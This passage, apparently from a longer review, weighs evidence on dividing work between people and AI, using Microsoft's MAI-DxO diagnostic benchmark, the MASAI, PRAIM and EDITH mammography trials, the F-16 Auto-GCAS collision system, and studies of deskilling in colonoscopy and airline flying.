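Many comparisons of people with AI still test the two separately. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test in *SDBench*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of a case that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A language model answers each question from the full record, and invents a realistic result if the record doesn't contain one. Another component scores the final diagnosis.

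EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives results for cases including 304 difficult ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | not given |

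The system's lead over doctors depends on whether they can use references. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Microsoft's researchers reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the 2026 figures, it is nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. The study did not include specialists or teams of doctors, who would often handle such difficult cases.

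No doctor used MAI-DxO in the study, so the results don't show how a hospital should divide the work. Doctors advised by MAI-DxO might have scored 90 per cent if they had caught some of its mistakes, or 60 per cent if they had often rejected correct diagnoses. The study also didn't test a rule for giving some cases to the AI and others to a doctor.

A rough calculation shows why overruling the system would be risky. If its mistakes on the difficult cases were independent of the doctors', only the system would be right in about 53 per cent of those cases, and only the doctor in about 6 per cent. A doctor who always knew when to overrule the system would be right in 89 per cent. But when only one of them was right, it would be the system almost nine times out of ten, so a doctor would need a specific reason to overrule it. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, the doctor could add even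 less.

These scores are evidence against the common plan of giving routine cases to the AI and difficult ones to people. A doctor would make about 47 more mistakes than the AI in every 100 difficult cases, but about 33 more in every 100 emergency cases. If doctors had to keep diagnosing some cases, for practice or because the law required it, they would do less harm by keeping the ordinary ones. The perfect split in the 1,000-case example was the opposite because the human was better at the unusual cases. This conclusion assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, and a specialist might still beat the AI on cases in their own field.

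The more lasting reason to keep a person involved may be to gather and check information. The AI in the test received accurate answers to its questions, but in an emergency department someone has to notice that the patient is confused, that the family's account doesn't fit the injury, or that a blood sample has the wrong name on it. Diagnosing from a correct record is only part of a doctor's work, and the study's results don't support handing the rest to AI.

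The next study may not settle the matter either. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it will test how well the tool can triage patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital. Patients will interact with the system while doctors assess them independently. According to EconoTimes, the study will compare the two sets of assessments. That would show how the system performs with real patients, but testing how doctors and the system work together would also require doctors to see its conclusions before deciding.

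### Advice on every case or handing over whole cases

An AI can advise a person on every case or handle some cases alone, as it partly does when it sorts mammograms by risk. Advice lets the person catch the AI's mistakes but exposes them to its influence on every case. If the AI handles some cases alone, it doesn't influence the person's judgement on the rest, but nobody catches the mistakes it makes on its own cases.

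In most of the older experiments, the AI only advised the human. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three that assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations outperformed the better of the human or AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve their readings. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion, and treated them as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. The researchers calculated from these results that it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI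 or to a radiologist working alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. This is the most direct comparison of dividing cases with giving radiologists AI advice, but nobody in the experiment worked with cases divided that way. Radiologists also did better when they had information about the patient's background, which supports keeping people on work where they have information the AI lacks.

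Error also depends on who decides which cases to hand over. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI classify images. When the AI chose which images to pass to a person, the results were better than the AI's alone, even if that person was not very good at the task. People did not benefit from choosing which images to pass to the AI because, although they were willing to use it, they misjudged which images they could classify correctly themselves. If the same is true of controllers, they would like choosing which conflicts to hand over, but it would not make traffic safer.

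Organisations often hand a whole job to an AI system but ask a person to watch and step in when needed. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels, with one chance to redirect it in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to solve problems itself. Only five participants were highly experienced, and all of them knew that the robot might get stuck. The same supervision arrangement can therefore lead to earlier or later intervention, depending on who is watching.

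An organisation that hands whole cases to the AI can check some of them by giving a random sample to a person who hasn't seen the AI's answers. This keeps the person's judgement independent and gives them some practice on ordinary cases, but it finds mistakes slowly. In the 1,000-case example, the AI gets 1 per cent of the 900 routine cases wrong. Someone who rechecked 18 of them, or 2 per cent, would come across a mistake about once in every 5,600 cases the organisation handled.

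## Trials of AI in cancer screening

Breast cancer screening gives unusually direct evidence about dividing work because a programme can set a rule for who reads each woman's X-rays, apply it to tens of thousands of women, and count the cancers found and missed.

Screening programmes in much of Europe ordinarily use double reading, in which two radiologists separately examine the same mammograms (X-rays of the breasts). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Each woman has four images, two of each breast. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, the two discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week,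 and only about 6 women in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer.

Double reading takes a lot of staff time and still misses cancers. In the German programme, it detected only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016 (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*).

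### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could determine which images needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI, and later excluded 19 of them.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. One radiologist read each examination with a low or intermediate score, and two read each examination with a high score. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each woman's images, but only radiologists could decide whether to recall her.

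*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results of the trial's three analyses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the last one.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
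| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Sending every examination to a single radiologist would have halved the number of readings, so roughly one in ten must have gone to two. The rate of false positives, meaning women who were recalled but turned out not to have cancer, was the same in both groups.

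An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers matter because a programme could find many harmless tumours and still miss the dangerous ones. The MASAI researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12 per cent fewer than the 93 in the other group, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

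The AI group had fewer of the most serious interval cancers, with 38 large ones against 48 in the comparison group, and 43 of the more aggressive types against 59. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* treats this as an established effect, but the counts are too small to establish one.

Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years, about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other six would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers the extra detection a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were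 small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which fits the panel's view. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI tested the AI's sorting and its marks together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. One radiologist with marks did at least as well as two without them on most images. Two radiologists with marks on every image might have found still more cancers, but that would not have reduced the number of readings.

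### The PRAIM study in Germany

In the German study, PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could use either ordinary software or a viewer with AI. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer.

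The viewer had two functions. One tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57 per cent of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The other, a safety net, covered the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist first read these without help, and a warning appeared only if the radiologist had judged the images to be clear. The warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

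In the AI group, 3,959 examinations met the safety net's threshold, but the warning appeared on only 2,233 because radiologists had already found many of them suspicious. Radiologists accepted the warning 1,077 times, which led them to recall 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. These were about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group, and Eisemann and colleagues think radiologists would otherwise have missed them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also correct.

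It matters whether people see the AI's output before or after judging the case themselves. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment saw the AI's prediction from the start and repeated its mistakes, whereas these radiologists had formed their own opinion before the warning came. However, radiologists see the "normal" tag before they open the images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even help here, since radiologists who trust the tag will recall fewer healthy women.

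The tag may also make radiologists miss cancers. Among tagged examinations, radiologists found one cancer in every 7,700 in the AI group and one in every 4,300 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference is borderline statistically significant. Radiologists may also have switched to the ordinary viewer when a tagged image looked odd to them, which could explain some of the difference. Still, automation bias would cause the same pattern.

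### How choosing the AI distorted the results

The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists were reading the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switching to their usual software for the rest. As a result, examinations the AI had tagged as normal made up 59 per cent of the AI group, compared with 53 per cent of the control group, so the AI group had easier work and fewer cancers to find. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

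They corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. The correction changed the results considerably.

| Measure, per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
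| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the correction, the AI group had about 8 per cent more detected cancers and clearly more recalls. Afterwards, it had 17.6 per cent more detected cancers (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent) and slightly fewer recalls. The difference in recalls presumably reversed because the radiologists who used the AI most tended to recall more women anyway.

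The correction probably moves the result in the right direction. Eisemann and colleagues chose the method by testing several on simulated data, and got similar results with different adjustments. They also ran a check in which the AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8 per cent, though with a margin of about 11 points either way. But a result that depends so heavily on a statistical model is weaker than one from random assignment, and some of the co-authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. About 60 per cent of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were an early form confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. MASAI's similar result makes PRAIM's more believable.

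Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI viewer, which makes the study a poor comparison but useful evidence about reliance and use. They used the viewer for about 40 per cent of the two main readings. Some pairs used it for almost everything and others hardly at all, although the AI offered all of them the same division of work. This was partly because the viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarged all four images together, and its markings did not display properly in meetings with colleagues who used other software. Radiologists who avoided it for difficult images may therefore have had no objection to the AI's role.

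Radiologists also had a good reason to use the AI for easy examinations, because their mean reading time was 39 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds for the others. Some of this difference may exist without AI, since normal images are quicker to read, but the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

### The proposal to separate the roles

If the AI can pick out normal images this reliably, a programme could stop showing them to radiologists. In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* urging hospitals to give AI and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

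- The AI does the first part of each case, such as gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

They mainly argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI rather than themselves, so they ignore good advice and follow bad advice. The evidence comes largely from experiments on advice and delegation, like the chest X-ray experiments described earlier. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that in one experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the 227 radiologists. Rajpurkar suggested letting the AI read the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's answer only when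 they are unsure.

Breast screening only partly supports the argument for separating human and AI work. In MASAI, radiologists working with the AI's marks did better than pairs of radiologists without them, so shared reading can succeed. ScreenTrustCAD tested an arrangement closer to separation, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI plus one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. A person still read every image in both studies.

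Rajpurkar and Topol asked for pilot programmes to test their models for dividing work before wider use, and expected hospitals to combine them. A trauma centre might let AI read chest X-rays first overnight but have doctors read first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

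### What could go wrong if AI cleared images alone

In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. If the UK, which screens 2.1 million women a year, cleared the same share of examinations unread, it would miss about 200 cancers a year that radiologists now find. The total number of cancers wrongly cleared would be higher, because radiologists will also have missed some.

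Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" images, the AI group would still have had 16.7 per cent more cancers found than the control group, with 15 per cent fewer recalls. But a programme could find the extra cancers without leaving any images unread, by keeping the safety net and having radiologists read everything. The gains from leaving the "normal" images unread are the time saved and the false alarms avoided, and these are large. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images had the "normal" tag and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven across the whole group.

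Radiologists would also lose practice on normal images. Removing the tagged examinations in PRAIM would have raised the proportion of cancers among the examinations radiologists read from one in 160 to one in 70. That might help them stay alert, but it could also distort their sense of what a normal breast looks like, especially for trainees who had never read the full range. The screening trials did not test radiologists' unaided skill after they had worked this way, and the evidence of skill loss that Sánchez reviews comes from colonoscopy. MASAI is a milder case because its radiologists still read ordinary images, though fewer.

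Liability is harder to estimate. If a woman cleared by the AI later develops cancer, a court has no radiologist's decision to examine, and the blame might fall on the screening programme or the manufacturer. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to assess the legal implications before AI replaces a human reading. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* considers reading by AI alone unlikely until legal, regulatory and social barriers change. Shared reading has legal risks too, since a radiologist who rejects a correct safety-net warning leaves a record of the rejection. Rajpurkar and Topol list liability among the reasons AI assistants have spread slowly in radiology, and propose that independent bodies certify AI for clinical use, in addition to the US Food and Drug Administration's safety checks.

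### What screening programmes had decided by late 2026

Sweden had moved furthest of the countries considered here. Many of its regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening when the interval cancer results came out in early 2026, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Those regions must have acted on earlier evidence, such as the improvements in detection and workload. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said the barrier to starting was low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems.

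The UK chose to run its own trial, EDITH, before changing its national programme. The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present system, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. An earlier Scottish study had found over 10 per cent more cancers with AI. University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says the study filled several evidence gaps that the UK's National Screening Committee had identified, but that the benefits and harms needed more research.

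ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the registration for the EDITH trial, describes two divisions of work that the trial will compare with ordinary double reading. In the first, an expert reads the images and the AI acts as the second reader. In the second, the AI sorts the images first, sending low-risk ones to one expert and high-risk ones to two. Images with a very high score always go to a further human review, so a reader cannot simply dismiss them. People make the final decision in every case. The researchers will count one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

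If AI would find one more cancer per 1,000 women, the UK programme misses about 2,100 earlier diagnoses for each year it waits for this evidence, though some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The trial plans to enrol women until November 2028 and to count interval cancers for three years, so the full results cannot arrive before late 2031, by which time the software being tested will be old.

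Ireland was at an earlier stage. *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the country's health service said in October 2026 it was exploring AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Radiographers take the images and radiologists interpret them, so software that reads mammograms would do little to ease that shortage.

### Whether the division of work caused adoption

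MASAI is strong evidence that its division of work performed well, but much weaker evidence about why Swedish regions adopted AI. The researchers randomly assigned women to different ways of having their mammograms read, but did not randomly offer regions or radiologists different arrangements. The regions might have adopted any arrangement that found more cancers with fewer staff.

People often cite staffing as a reason to use AI in screening. According to ecancer, the MASAI researchers thought their findings could justify adoption, particularly where health workers are scarce. The UK trial aims partly to free radiologists to diagnose and treat patients, and the UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* links it to cutting waiting lists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the trial but warned that it would not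 meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The division of work could still affect adoption through staffing. An AI that sorts images reduces the number of human readings, while one that acts as a third reader adds work, even if it finds more cancers. A programme short of radiologists therefore has a reason to choose sorting. In the Singapore survey, however, more radiologists favoured AI as a companion reader than as a way to sort cases, so employers and radiologists may prefer different arrangements.

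Having a radiologist read every image may also have helped adoption, because it avoids the hardest legal questions and makes the change easier to defend to patients. But MASAI and EDITH both included this safeguard from the start, so they cannot show whether programmes would have refused AI without it.

EDITH could provide better evidence about the operators. Each centre will use all three arrangements, randomly assigned to each day's clinic, so the same staff will work under all of them. The researchers plan to record how readers behave and, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, how the workforce feels about the AI. They could therefore ask radiologists which arrangement they prefer after using all three, instead of asking them to imagine it. The government and the screening services will still decide, and may choose the cheapest safe arrangement over the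 one radiologists prefer.

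## Studies of operators after years of use

A trial such as EDITH records what operators do and think while a system is new. It can't show whether they will still want the system years later, or how their abilities will have changed. Researchers have to study systems already in service to find that out, and they rarely control who uses them or when.

### Taking control from fighter pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, looking at something else or unconscious after a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the aircraft clear when this is about to happen. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of deaths in F-16s to such crashes, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the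 system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape at that moment, and compares it with a stored terrain map. The software does not intervene as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. According to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's US-based fighter units, the system prompts the pilot to pull away when a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), then returns control.

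This is close to level 6 on the National Research Council's scale, where the machine acts unless the human responds in time. Pilots can also cancel a recovery that has begun, so the machine doesn't have authority in the Council's strict sense. But an unconscious pilot can neither cancel a recovery nor consent to one, so a system that waited for consent wouldn't help that pilot.

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* describes, as an example of the first rule, how the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a wrong reading could make it steer into the ground. Under the second rule, the system acts only when a collision is imminent, even when acting earlier would be safer.

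Preventing collisions comes last among the design priorities, which means the designers accepted that the system would miss some crashes. They did so because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and those who found the system a nuisance might switch it off, leaving it unable to prevent any crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the development team soon decided the system had to be "nuisance free".

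An invented example shows why unwanted activations matter so much. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and the system prevents two crashes a year. If it also activates needlessly once every 1,000 hours, there will be 100 needless activations for every crash prevented. A pilot who flies 200 hours a year would have one about every five years, and would probably never need the system. Most pilots would therefore experience needless activations themselves but only hear about the crashes the system prevented.

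### How pilots came to trust the system

Pilots at first fiercely resisted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, even though it could save their lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier. Other factors also contributed to the delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates serious work on an operational version to 2007, and older F-16s needed their own design, which Griffin, Turner and colleagues described in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (2012).

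Researchers first studied the test pilots who had helped to develop the system. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that the system's design suited the pilots' culture and the Air Force's mission. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the lack of nuisance activations, on training that let them verify the system's reliability, and on an escape manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves. The finding about the manoeuvre resembles Westin's finding that controllers accept more advice when it matches their own method. But test pilots know far more about a system than ordinary users do, and these pilots had a stake in the one they were assessing.

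Between 2015 and 2018, the researchers then interviewed or surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons, including 142 who answered one online survey. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of interviews. Pilots generally trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism. Their trust grew as it performed reliably and saved lives. When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame faulty hardware, which may have protected their opinion of the system as a whole.

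The pilots also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers. In the mathematical model of reputation described earlier, workers override a better algorithm to look skilled. These pilots apparently did not feel that pressure, perhaps because any of them could lose consciousness in a hard turn.

The first save credited to the system happened in Syria. The slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four saves, and the laboratory's later total is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. These counts are unusually good evidence of benefit because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading. The saves' effect on trust is harder to isolate, because pilots were also gaining experience with the system over the same years and nobody compared those who had heard about the saves with those who had not. Interviews are also better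 suited to learning pilots' reasons than to measuring how much their trust changed.

The pilot's display shows how close the system is to activating, and Ho and colleagues found that this cue might change how pilots fly. If some pilots used it to judge how low they could safely go, they would give up part of the margin the system was meant to add.

### Why pilots accepted what controllers refused

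Controllers began to reject automation at the point where it acts without their consent, yet F-16 pilots accepted a system that does this. Much of the difference is probably because the pilots' system has a narrow job. A controller whose tool sends turn instructions loses work they enjoy and has to monitor the tool instead. The F-16 system monitors the pilot, who still does all the flying. Fitts and his co-authors had recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people in this way.

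Pilots also have much less reason to disagree with the machine, because they all want to avoid hitting the ground and the lives it saves are their own. Two controllers, by contrast, may prefer different turns for the same pair of aircraft. The machine acts when the pilot has almost no time left to choose anything else, so it rarely overrides a real decision.

The pilots' early resistance complicates this explanation, because they opposed the system before they had flown with it, much as controllers oppose tools they can only imagine. They may have accepted it later because its role was narrow, because they saw it work, or because engineers had reduced the nuisance activations. Their history doesn't show which of these causes mattered, but it supports the prediction that opinions of a system before it arrives are a poor guide to its later use.

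Researchers could test the explanation by offering controllers two tools, one that sends an instruction to turn two minutes before two aircraft come too close, and another that sends it only in the last seconds, after the controller has failed to react. If controllers refused the early tool but accepted the late one, their objection would be to losing their work rather than to machine authority itself.

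### Polish doctors on days without AI

Auto-GCAS barely affects how much practice pilots get, so it provides little evidence on deskilling. AI in colonoscopy provides better evidence because it helps with a task doctors do throughout the examination. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

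Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

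The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

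Several other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

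The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for both, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination. Sánchez adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, since the earlier period was mostly in autumn and the later one mostly in winter.

The fall in detection rates was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 per cent to 22.4, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall. Some of the high starting rates may have been due to luck, in which case they would have fallen even without AI. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate, 0.062 per examination before and 0.063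 after.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. In a separate trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors would have found adenomas in about 21 per cent of these examinations without its help. That is close to the 22.4 per cent they found in examinations done without AI after its introduction. So whatever lowered detection seems to have affected both kinds of examination about equally. This would happen if doctors had become less careful, but also if patients had fewer adenomas.

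### Later studies of the same question

The most direct challenge to the Polish result came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a somewhat different measure from the Polish study's. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

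| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

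Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. But Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), studied a Japanese hospital where doctors also alternated, because only half the examination rooms had AI. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Over three years, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. If alternating had harmed the Polish doctors within three months, it would probably have harmed the Japanese doctors within three years, unless something else differed between the hospitals.

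In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East used the Japanese data to raise a different worry, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. They pointed out that doctors found serious lesions more often without AI, including 31 invasive cancers against 16 with AI in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the overall difference in advanced growths was not significant. They also argued that doctors would not need AI to see the cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across. Chance alone would split 47 cancers that unevenly about one time in 25. The researchers had not assigned patients at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that matching did not remove.

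Learning a skill with AI may affect people differently from adding AI to a skill they already have. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that Polish trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained without it. But the study had only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in individual talent.

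Together, these studies don't establish that AI in colonoscopy causes deskilling, but the Polish result is a good reason to look for it elsewhere, especially after longer use. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system took over whole tasks, while colonoscopy AI leaves the doctor looking at every image, so the accountants had much less practice than the doctors.

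### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots have worked with highly automated aircraft for decades, and some of their skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, also identifies these cognitive skills as the ones that weaken.

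Bainbridge predicted that operators who only monitored would lose skill. Casner's results support her more on mental skills than on manual ones. The pilots whose minds wandered most while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks, so the loss may depend on whether pilots keep following the flight. It is equally possible that pilots who find navigation hard are more likely to stop following the flight.

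Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for their licence. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the flight path less accurately than short-haul pilots.

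These findings are compatible with Casner's. A pilot can lose some precision and still fly an acceptable approach, so a study that measures small deviations will detect a decline that a broader grade misses. However, none of the three studies followed the same pilots over time. Gillen had no record of how well his 30 pilots had flown before they worked with automation, so some may always have been below the standard.

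### Mode confusion

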